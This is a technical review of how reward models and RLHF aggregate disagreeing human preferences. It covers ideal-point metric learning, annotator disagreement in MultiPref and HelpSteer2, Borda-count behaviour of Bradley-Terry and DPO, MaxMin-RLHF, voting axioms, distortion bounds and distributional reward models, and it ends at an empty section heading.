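Preference comparisons raise the same problem in a form that can be worked out exactly. In the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, each person has a favourite position u in the space of items and prefers whichever item is closer to it. This allows for someone who likes answers of moderate length, whereas a reward that rises steadily with length does not. Early versions used ordinary distance. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, showed how to learn the distance as well, from one person's choices. The squared distance from item x to the ideal point is

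(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u),

where the table of numbers M, called the metric, sets how much each dimension counts and how dimensions interact. Interactions matter when, for example, the material a buyer wants in a shoe depends on whether it costs $50 or $200. On the usual reading, the metric describes a person's conceptual space and the ideal point describes her preference.

Suppose that annotators judge chatbot answers on detail and caution. One answer is at (3, 1), detailed but not cautious, and the other at (1, 2), brief and somewhat more cautious. Three annotators differ as follows:

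| Annotator | Weights | Ideal point | Squared distance to (3, 1) | Squared distance to (1, 2) | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 4 | 5 | (3, 1) |
| Bea | (0.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | 6 | 3.5 | (1, 2) |
| Cara | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 8 | 1 | (1, 2) |

Bea wants the same answer as Ana but sees differences in caution as larger, and differences in detail as smaller, than Ana does. Cara sees the answers as Ana does but wants less detail. Both choose (1, 2), so we can't tell from this comparison whether an annotator differs from Ana as Bea does or as Cara does.

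A second comparison separates Bea from Cara. Offered (3, 2) and (1, 2), which differ only in detail, Bea picks the detailed answer and Cara the brief one. But an annotator with equal weights and an ideal point at (2.5, 3.75) would make the same choices as Bea on both pairs. The differences between her squared distances to the two answers would also match Bea's, at 2.5 on the first pair and 2 on the second.

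### How many answers it takes

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, worked out how many answers are enough when people share a metric but have their own ideal points. For items x and y, the difference between the squared distances is

xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2uᵀM(x − y).

The unknowns M and u are hard to solve for because they are multiplied together. Canal and colleagues therefore define v = −2Mu, which makes the expression linear in M and v. Once M and v are known, u can be computed, provided that M gives every dimension nonzero weight.

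The minimum number of answers then equals the number of unknowns. With d dimensions, the metric has D = d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers and each ideal point has d. One person alone must give at least D + d answers, which is 5 in the example with detail and caution. If K people share the metric, they need at least D + Kd answers between them, or d + D/K each on average. With 1,000 dimensions, one person would need to give 501,500 answers, but 10,000 people would need only about 1,050 each. Canal and colleagues proved that suitably chosen pairs can achieve this minimum.

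These counts assume that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is. Real annotators only pick an item, and sometimes pick inconsistently. Canal and colleagues proved that, for such choices, the number of answers needed per person for good predictions still grows roughly as d + d²/K. If the probability of each choice follows a known curve, such as the logistic function, the estimates of the metric and the ideal points also approach the true values as answers accumulate. When only r combinations of the dimensions matter, the number of answers needed per person can fall to the order of r.

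Adding people doesn't help if each of them answers too few questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, proved that when each person gives at most d answers about items in general position in d dimensions, the answers are consistent with every possible metric. This is true even with infinitely many people and exact answers, because each new person adds d unknowns. Bea's two comparisons in two dimensions are an example, since an annotator with different weights matched them exactly.

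There is an exception when the items fall into categories that each vary in only a few ways. People can then answer a few questions about items within each category, and the researcher can combine the categories' metrics into a complete one. Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. This method might suit chatbot answers if recipes, for example, differ from one another in only a few ways. But a network may represent those answers with thousands of numbers, and someone would first have to find the few that matter.

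### When the metric differs between people

If everyone has their own metric, pooling no longer reduces the number of answers each person must give, because each must give D + d answers alone. Fitting a shared metric anyway can also misrepresent people. If a developer assumes equal weights, Bea's two choices fit an ideal point at (2.5, 3.75). The fitted model then represents her as wanting less detail and more caution than she does, so a difference in concepts appears as a difference in values. Further answers would expose the error, because Bea is indifferent between (3, 4) and (3, 2), while the model clearly favours (3, 4). But in a pooled dataset, her answers to such questions could easily be mistaken for noise.

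Canal and colleagues fitted models with shared and separate metrics to the colour preferences of 48 people, who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The shared metric predicted other choices slightly better when each person contributed fewer than 20 comparisons to the fit, but separate metrics did better with many comparisons. This suggests that people's metrics differ, although more flexible models may also capture other ways people depart from the ideal-point model. Because there were only three dimensions, learning a separate metric took unusually few comparisons.

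The colour data also cast doubt on treating the metric as a conceptual space. Canal and colleagues described the colours in CIELAB, a system designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people. If the same metric were behind both preference and similarity, CIELAB distances should have predicted choices well, but they did markedly worse than a learned metric in which lightness counted far more than hue. People can see that two hues are very different without strongly preferring one of them.

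A metric learned from preferences therefore mixes what people notice with what they care about, so Bea's unusual weights could reflect her values after all. An odd-one-out task could help separate the two because it measures similarity rather than preference. If Bea's similarity judgements match Ana's but the metric behind her preferences doesn't, she probably sees the answers as Ana does and cares about different things. If both differ in the same way, a difference in concepts is more likely. Even with the metric known, the developer would need about d preference comparisons from Bea to locate her ideal point.

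### What annotators of chatbot answers disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what causes disagreement in language-model feedback. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and rated one answer slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

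"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" counts a pair of answers as diverging if annotators preferred different ones, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The paper identifies ten causes of disagreement, based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to about 160 per cent.

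| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| What the model is able to do | 4 | 4 |
| Answering versus refusing | 5 | 4 |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20 | 0 |
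| Errors in the answers | 14 | 24 |

Answer length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Disagreement over safety and kinds of refusal appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so how common each cause is depends heavily on the prompts. Even disagreement over answers with mistakes didn't always mean that an annotator had been careless, since some mistakes were hard to spot and annotators could also differ over how much a mistake mattered.

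The categories describe how the two answers differ, which often doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. Disagreement is most clearly about concepts when a request has several readings. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model described itself as a robust database and another displayed a command prompt, and annotators could reasonably differ about what the user had asked for. Differences in aesthetic taste look more like disagreement about values. Disagreement about length could be of either kind. One annotator may want a shorter answer, while another wants the same length but treats extra words as a smaller fault. These are Cara's and Bea's positions in a single dimension of a larger space. An annotator who rejects advice on physically disciplining a pet may count a light tap as cruelty, or may think that a chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject at all.

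The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations of the prompts and answers. Three of them labelled a further 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. So readers can apply the categories with some consistency, but the annotators themselves might have given different reasons.

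### How ordinary reward models score split cases

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every annotator's choice separately. They measured how strongly each model favoured one answer on new pairs. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the answer it favoured, so the lowest possible figure is 0.5.

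| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

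The models scored pairs that split the annotators much like pairs on which everybody agreed. Training on all the labels made the models less decisive about every pair, but hardly helped them tell the two kinds apart. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, a two-to-one vote produced a smaller gap in reward than a unanimous vote would, but that pair was in the training data. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, and these models had not learned to.

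The researchers checked this by treating a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement and measuring how often this would rank a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the four Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. The samples were fairly small, with 178 diverging pairs in MultiPref and 147 in HelpSteer2, but no result suggests that the size of the gap helps identify disagreement.

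Language models used as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74 per cent of pairs where annotators diverged and 73 per cent of pairs where agreement was high. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57 and 65 per cent. When annotators had split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent.

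On ambiguous requests, the judges also gave lower scores to answers that asked for clarification (6.9 out of 10 on average) than to answers that covered several readings (8.5). Users might well prefer an immediate answer too. But a developer who relies on such scores has a reason to train models not to ask, and asking may be the most direct way to discover a difference in concepts.

### Asking about the disagreement

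*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes how collaborators can repair such differences through conversation. In its main example, a client asks a designer to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer adds bright colours and cartoons, but the client had imagined bold shapes and less text. If the client says only that the result is too childish, the designer has to guess what to change. Under the framework, they instead identify where their interpretations differ: which features matter, what they should look like, how they depend on one another, what is ruled out, or which has priority.

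The client might make the repair by supplying a missing fact, such as that people will see the poster from across a hallway. She might also offer a comparison, such as a children's museum instead of a birthday party, or say directly that readability matters more than novelty. The response may reveal another difference, and the exchange continues until any remaining difference no longer matters for the task. On this account, collaborators never need identical concepts, which also weakens the claim that concepts must be aligned before values.

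A similar conversation could clarify the painkiller disagreement, in which one annotator rejects an answer that gives dosage figures. Asking for her reason may not settle it, because "it could hurt someone" fits both explanations. Asking whether the same figures are dangerous advice on the leaflet in the packet would be more informative. If she says yes, she groups the figures differently from her colleagues. If she says no but still wants a chatbot to withhold them, the disagreement is about how careful a chatbot should be. The annotators could then agree on a definition of harmful advice and judge some new pairs. If her choices then match the others', the definition was probably the problem.

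The last step can mislead, because she may change her choices only to follow the new instruction. Asking her which answer she would want for herself, apart from the guidelines, would help to check this. The framework itself also doesn't separate concepts from values. Subramonyam and colleagues count differences in priorities and desired outcomes as conceptual, so two people could complete a "conceptual repair" by compromising on what they want. They support the framework with theory and worked examples of how a repair might go, but not with evidence of how often one would succeed.

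Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a tool that could make it easier for annotators to start discussing why they disagree. For an open question, a language model generates a tree of the decisions that lead to different answers. If the question is whether we should fear death, one decision is whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. A user can trace two answers back to the decision where they diverge. Two annotators who disagree could do the same with their own answers, to see whether the difference comes from an assumption, a reading of the question or a value.

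Fifteen people tried the tool in philosophy, poetry and annotation for AI alignment. Those doing annotation described how an assistant should handle a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after working through the tree. Participants said the tool helped them see the decisions behind an answer. However, they always used it after the ordinary method, so some of the benefit could have come from thinking about the question a second time. In a stricter test, researchers would create disagreements between pairs of annotators, by teaching them different definitions or assigning them different goals, and count how often each method identified the source.

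## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

Developers can seldom ask annotators why they disagreed. Most have only a file of anonymous comparisons, and they fit one reward to it. That reward may not match what the annotators want on average, even with unlimited comparisons and honest answers.

### Ranking by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The paper proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to data with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others across all voters.

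Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons that x wins against y, with p(x, x) set at one half. The Borda count B(x) is the average of p(x, y) over all m outputs. If every pair is equally likely to come up and the reward can take any value for any output, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

Σ_y σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y p(x, y) = m × B(x).

In other words, the fitted model predicts the right number of wins for each output. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every x, so an output with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward.

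The same holds for DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, the higher an output's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

If annotators choose without error, an output's Borda count is the average percentile at which they place it. An annotator who prefers an output to 90 per cent of the alternatives contributes a value of about 0.9 to that average, whether she likes it slightly more than those alternatives or far more.

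### When a minority cares more

Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators prefer x to y by 1 unit of utility and 30 per cent prefer y to x by 4. Average utility favours y by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. If each annotator chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model, x wins a share of

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517

of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours x by ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07.

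Strength of preference has a limited effect. The minority chooses y 98 per cent of the time, while the majority chooses x only 73 per cent of the time, so a 70–30 split among people produces an almost even split in choices. But because nobody can choose y more than 100 per cent of the time, x would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons even if the minority preferred y by 40 units instead of 4.

Further training can enlarge the small lead. If the starting model gives x and y equally often and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, the trained model gives x about two thirds of the time. This lowers average utility, but annotators get the answer they prefer about 57 per cent of the time on average, up from 50, because more of them prefer x. Training therefore produces an average gain only if preferences are counted equally rather than weighted by strength.

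Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

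### Two populations behind the same data

In a second pool, every annotator prefers x by 0.07, and x again wins 51.7 per cent of comparisons. Average utility favours y in the first pool and x in the second, but anonymous comparisons from the two pools look identical, however many are collected. No method can therefore determine from these data alone which answer has the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem arises in general, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the difference in reward. They also showed that the usual statistical methods, which fit a model by minimising an average loss, can't consistently estimate from anonymous data how much people's preferences vary, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons how serious the problem is.

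Each person's utility for an output equals the average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across outputs and have the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each one, the Borda order matches the order of average utility, and the fitted reward ranks outputs correctly. Misclicks and passing moods may come close to meeting these conditions, but a stable taste for long answers does not, because someone with that taste deviates in the same direction for every long answer.

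### The effect of which answers are compared

With more than two outputs, an answer's reward also depends on what the developer compared it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

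The second answer is best on average and narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons, but the first beats the third by a wider margin than the second does. If the first two answers appear equally often, raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2 to 4 per cent makes the first answer rank highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

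Pooling can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer a medium one. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium summary. But the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest fitted reward.

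Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top answer for 136. They calculated the comparisons from the survey responses and used a few broad groups, so the 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often this would happen with chatbot feedback. It does suggest that the order can change for a substantial minority of questions.

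### The MaxMin-RLHF argument

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, make a stronger claim, that a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. They compare the pooled model with one trained for a single group. The "alignment gap" is how much worse the pooled model scores by that group's own reward, after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their argument rests on five premises:

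1. The population consists of a fixed number of groups. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and has its own choice probabilities.
2. With unlimited data, the fitted reward reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares.
3. Every reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features have a maximum size D. Rewards with similar weights therefore produce similar choices, so a group whose choices differ from the pool's must also have different weights.
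4. Group u is unusual. It is farther from some group j than any other group is, by a margin ε greater than zero.
5. The penalty ensures that each reward has one best model, and that every other model scores lower by that reward.

The first four premises imply that the pooled weights differ from group u's weights by at least ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D). Adding the fifth, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that

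alignment gap ≥ λ ε (1 − η(u)) / (64 τ² L D²).

Here λ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and L grows as the smallest probability the model assigns to any answer shrinks. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or more unusual.

The proof supports only a weaker bound. Its last step should square the difference in weights, but it leaves the numerator as ε(1 − η(u)). Correcting this to ε²(1 − η(u))² cuts the bound by about three quarters for a group that supplies 20 per cent of the data and has an ε of 0.3. The second premise is also doubtful. Shirali and colleagues show that one Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several, so with three or more outputs the fitted reward usually only approximates the average probabilities.

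Even the corrected bound would show only that the gap exists. A chatbot can produce a huge number of answers, most with tiny probabilities, which makes L huge and the guaranteed gap close to zero. The theorem also compares the single model with the best possible model for each group, and no single model can be the best for two groups that want different things, whatever method produced it. The theorem is therefore more about a limit on serving everyone with one model than about a fault specific to the single reward. The developer can still influence which group bears the gap.

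### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose to maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

maximise over models: (lowest expected reward of any group) − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The developer first has to find the groups. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that makes her recorded choices most probable, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. Then, at each step of training the language model, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward. The method needs data that show which comparisons came from the same annotator, so it does not contradict the results about anonymous data.

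In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Among the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and the rest preferred short ones. The single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. GPT-4 stood in for annotators with opposite instructions, such as preferring answers that a schoolchild could understand or answers that only a PhD student could. When these two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the reward model predicted 72 per cent of that group's choices and 42 per cent of the second group's.

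The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original Tulu 2's on 50 prompts. The table shows the trained models' win rates by each group's preferences, majority first.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / full | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
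| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

A figure below 50 means the group preferred the model from before training, so its gain was negative. At 10 to 1, all three minorities had negative gains, while every majority gained. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but the pattern across the three experiments is more convincing than any single result.

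The advantage of the max-min method is harder to judge. It appears to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the fair comparison is with the equal-groups row. In that comparison, it is ahead by 8 points for the expert group and by 1 to 3 points for the others. The method also sorted every simulated annotator correctly within four rounds. But clustering was unusually easy because the annotators were split into two camps with opposite instructions, and real annotators seldom divide that way.

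A deeper objection follows from a theorem of Shirali and colleagues. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. Suppose that group A's rewards for x and y are 4 and 1, and group B's are 0 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 for x and 1 for y, so the max-min rule picks y. After adding 10 to group B's rewards, the lowest is 4 for x and 1 for y, so the rule picks x. The average favours x by 0.5 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way to combine people's rewards for an output so that such additions don't change which output is preferred. A developer could avoid the problem by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, but would still have to decide whether groups' improvements are comparable.

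### Voting axioms

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, offers tests of a combining method that don't require comparing strengths of preference. Pareto optimality requires the combined ranking to place a above b if everyone does. Under pairwise majority consistency, if a possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return it.

Fitting an unrestricted reward passes the first test, because an output that everyone ranks higher has a higher percentile in everyone's ranking. It fails the second, because an output that a majority prefers to every alternative may not get the highest reward. Suppose three of five annotators rank a, b, c in that order, and the other two rank b, c, a. The majority prefers a to both alternatives, but a wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and b wins 70 per cent, so b gets the highest reward.

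Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, an annotator who ranks a first could help it by claiming to prefer c to b. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a weakness of training on people's feedback. But an annotator would need some idea of which answers were close rivals in the whole pool to exploit it deliberately.

Real reward models don't set each answer's value independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Their main theorem, as summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that any method that fits such a reward by minimising a loss from a broad family, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both axioms.

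A small example shows how it can reverse even a unanimous preference. Two thirds of annotators like detail and one third dislike it, but all of them slightly favour caution. They make three comparisons equally often, without error, with answers placed by detail and caution:

- (1, 0) against (0, 0): two thirds choose the more detailed answer.
- (3, 1) against (0, 0): two thirds again choose the more detailed answer.
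- (0, 0.01) against (0, 0): everyone chooses the slightly more cautious answer.

The first comparison suggests a weight of about 0.69 on detail. With that weight, detail alone would give (3, 1) three times the lead of (1, 0), yet (3, 1) wins no more often. A weighted sum can fit both results only with a negative weight on caution. The third comparison favors a positive weight, but the difference in caution is so small that it barely affects the fit. The best fit has weights of 0.63 on detail and −1.16 on caution, so it ranks (0, 0) above (0, 0.01), although everyone prefers (0, 0.01).

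It is unclear how much this affects large reward models. Their last layer is a weighted sum, but Liu and colleagues list language models whose representations contain 768 to more than 12,000 numbers, and training can change those numbers as well as the weights. The comparison between elections and chatbots is also looser than the axioms might suggest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of related outputs and changes as data collection continues.

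Researchers have begun to fix these violations. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates both axioms less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real preference data. Near-duplicate answers can also distort a Borda count by appearing as extra opponents. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work from 2025 that prevents this by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss.

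### Bounds on lost welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much harm a bad ranking does, which the axioms don't show. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. In its model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, an annotator comparing an answer of utility 1 with one of utility 0 prefers the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time.

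If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

once there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population whose choices don't show which answer has the highest average utility. At β = 5, about 20 per cent of people have utility 1 for answer a and 0 for everything else. The other 80 per cent have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for every other answer. The population's choices then split evenly between any two answers, because the minority's strong preference for a balances the majority's weak preference against it, and everyone is indifferent between the other answers. Average utility is about 0.20 for a and 0.08 for each of the others, but a method using only these choices has to guess which answer is a.

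Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 at β = 5, and that for large β it can be at least about β. The earlier example fits this framework at β = 4 if 70 per cent of people prefer x by 0.25 and 30 per cent prefer y by 1. If each person's less preferred answer has utility 0, x has an average utility of 0.175 and y has 0.3, so the distortion is 1.7.

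The penalty can make the distortion far worse. Suppose that annotators nearly always compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards of a and b then depend mainly on how they do against c. A tiny minority that loves b can raise its reward above a's, even though a has much higher average utility. The penalty keeps the trained model from switching to c, so it gives b. The distortion here grows exponentially with β. This example works only if the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers and the starting model's answers come from the same distribution.

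An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible bound with or without the penalty. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. It uses the win rates directly instead of fitting them to a single reward scale. Its guarantee is about average utility, so a group within the population can still do badly.

### The case for one reward

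These are worst cases, and much of the disagreement in ordinary data is milder. People waver between answers they like about equally, and a single comparison is weak evidence of what someone prefers. Pooling everyone's comparisons averages out this noise, while splitting them by annotator leaves less evidence about each person. Noise can't explain all the disagreement, but in the two datasets Zhang and colleagues examined, annotators clearly diverged on only a minority of pairs. When everyone prefers the same answer, an unrestricted reward ranks it higher, whatever else they disagree about.

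Even when annotators disagree sharply, a single reward may still match their average reward on many pairs. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A single reward fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. Using labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9 per cent. The types differed only in the length they preferred, so real differences could be harder to average.

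Borda count is a reasonable rule in its own right. Every annotator has the same influence, and a small group can't dominate by holding extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the example with five annotators, many committees would choose the Borda winner b, which is everyone's first or second choice, over the majority's favourite a, which is last for two people.

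The strongest objection to the welfare results is that comparisons may not measure how much people care. In the case with 70 and 30 per cent, "4 units" means only that the minority chooses y 98 per cent of the time. They might care a great deal, or they might care no more than everyone else but click more carefully. If both groups care equally, average utility favours x by 0.4, and the fitted reward correctly ranks x higher. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same β and utilities on a single scale from 0 to 1. Their mathematics depends on these assumptions, but no set of comparisons can confirm them.

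This objection weakens the case against Borda count but doesn't show that all preferences matter equally. In the Pell Grant example, the evidence that some students have more at stake comes from how the information affects each of them. A developer can use such evidence even if the comparisons can't provide it.

### What more information would allow

The impossibility results apply to anonymous comparisons, and other kinds of feedback can avoid them. If annotators rate each output and the developer fits a reward to the ratings by least squares, the reward converges to the average rating. This recovers average utility if people use the scale in the same way, which is again an assumption about how to compare different people's utilities.

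A model can also use information about its user. If two equally common types of user want opposite answers, any fixed mixture of the two gives users the answer they prefer half the time on average, while a model that is given the user's type can always produce the preferred answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible welfare bound to every group at once, even when groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison per person, but it also requires data on which groups each person belongs to. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

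In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the method's distortion was 1.08 for the group that fared worst, against 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. If members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches the ideal value of 1. The original worst-case bound still applies if knowing people's groups doesn't help predict what they want.

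Another solution is to collect several answers from each annotator. Two can be enough to distinguish the pools that looked identical. Suppose each person compares x and y twice, far enough apart to forget the first answer, and makes independent errors. In the pool split 70 to 30, 37 per cent of people choose x both times. In the pool where everyone prefers x by 0.07, only 27 per cent do. Shirali and colleagues show how to use linked pairs of comparisons to estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO.

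Recovering the average exactly can require much richer data. If one person of every type labels each pair and all the types are equally common, the cases where everyone agrees are enough to recover it. Treat the 70–30 pool as ten types, seven preferring x by 1 and three preferring y by 4. Unanimous votes for y are then e⁵, or about 148, times as common as unanimous votes for x, which correctly reflects the average. But all ten agree only about once in 10,000 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the answer that is best on average only if it discards every case of disagreement. Fitting a reward model to each type and then averaging the rewards avoids discarding these cases, but it requires training and storing several models.

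## Reward models that record disagreement

A developer can train one shared reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, instead of training a separate model for every type of annotator. This distributional reward model can predict a narrow spread for an answer that everyone finds adequate and a wide spread for one that some annotators love and others hate, even if both answers have the same average score.

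### Three ways to represent a spread

The mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues outputs two numbers for an answer x, an average score μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x). It treats the score that a randomly chosen annotator would give x as a draw from a normal distribution. The difference between two independent draws is also normal, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

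where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same S-shape as the logistic function. If the annotator chose x, the loss for that comparison is −log P(x preferred to y).

The variance s² should capture the effect of hidden context, such as who is judging, rather than the model's uncertainty about answers that are rare in its training data. More data reduces that uncertainty, but the variance remains if annotators want different things.

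The formula treats the two scores as independent, although the same annotator judges both answers. Suppose annotators differ so much in their taste for length that the scores of two long answers each have a standard deviation of 3, but everyone scores the first answer higher by 1. Everyone would choose the first, yet the formula predicts that only 59 per cent would. To fit unanimous choices, the model has to shrink the standard deviations relative to the gap between the average scores, so it understates how much tastes differ.

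The categorical version replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent two opposed groups of annotators, which a normal curve would merge into one broad group. But its loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so the even spacing is a convention that affects any average or variance calculated from the scores.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that each score the same answer, which gives a spread of scores. If all the models train on the same pooled comparisons, their scores differ mainly where data are scarce, and with enough data they converge no matter how divided the annotators are. To record disagreement, a developer has to train the models to differ, for example so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

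### The first tests

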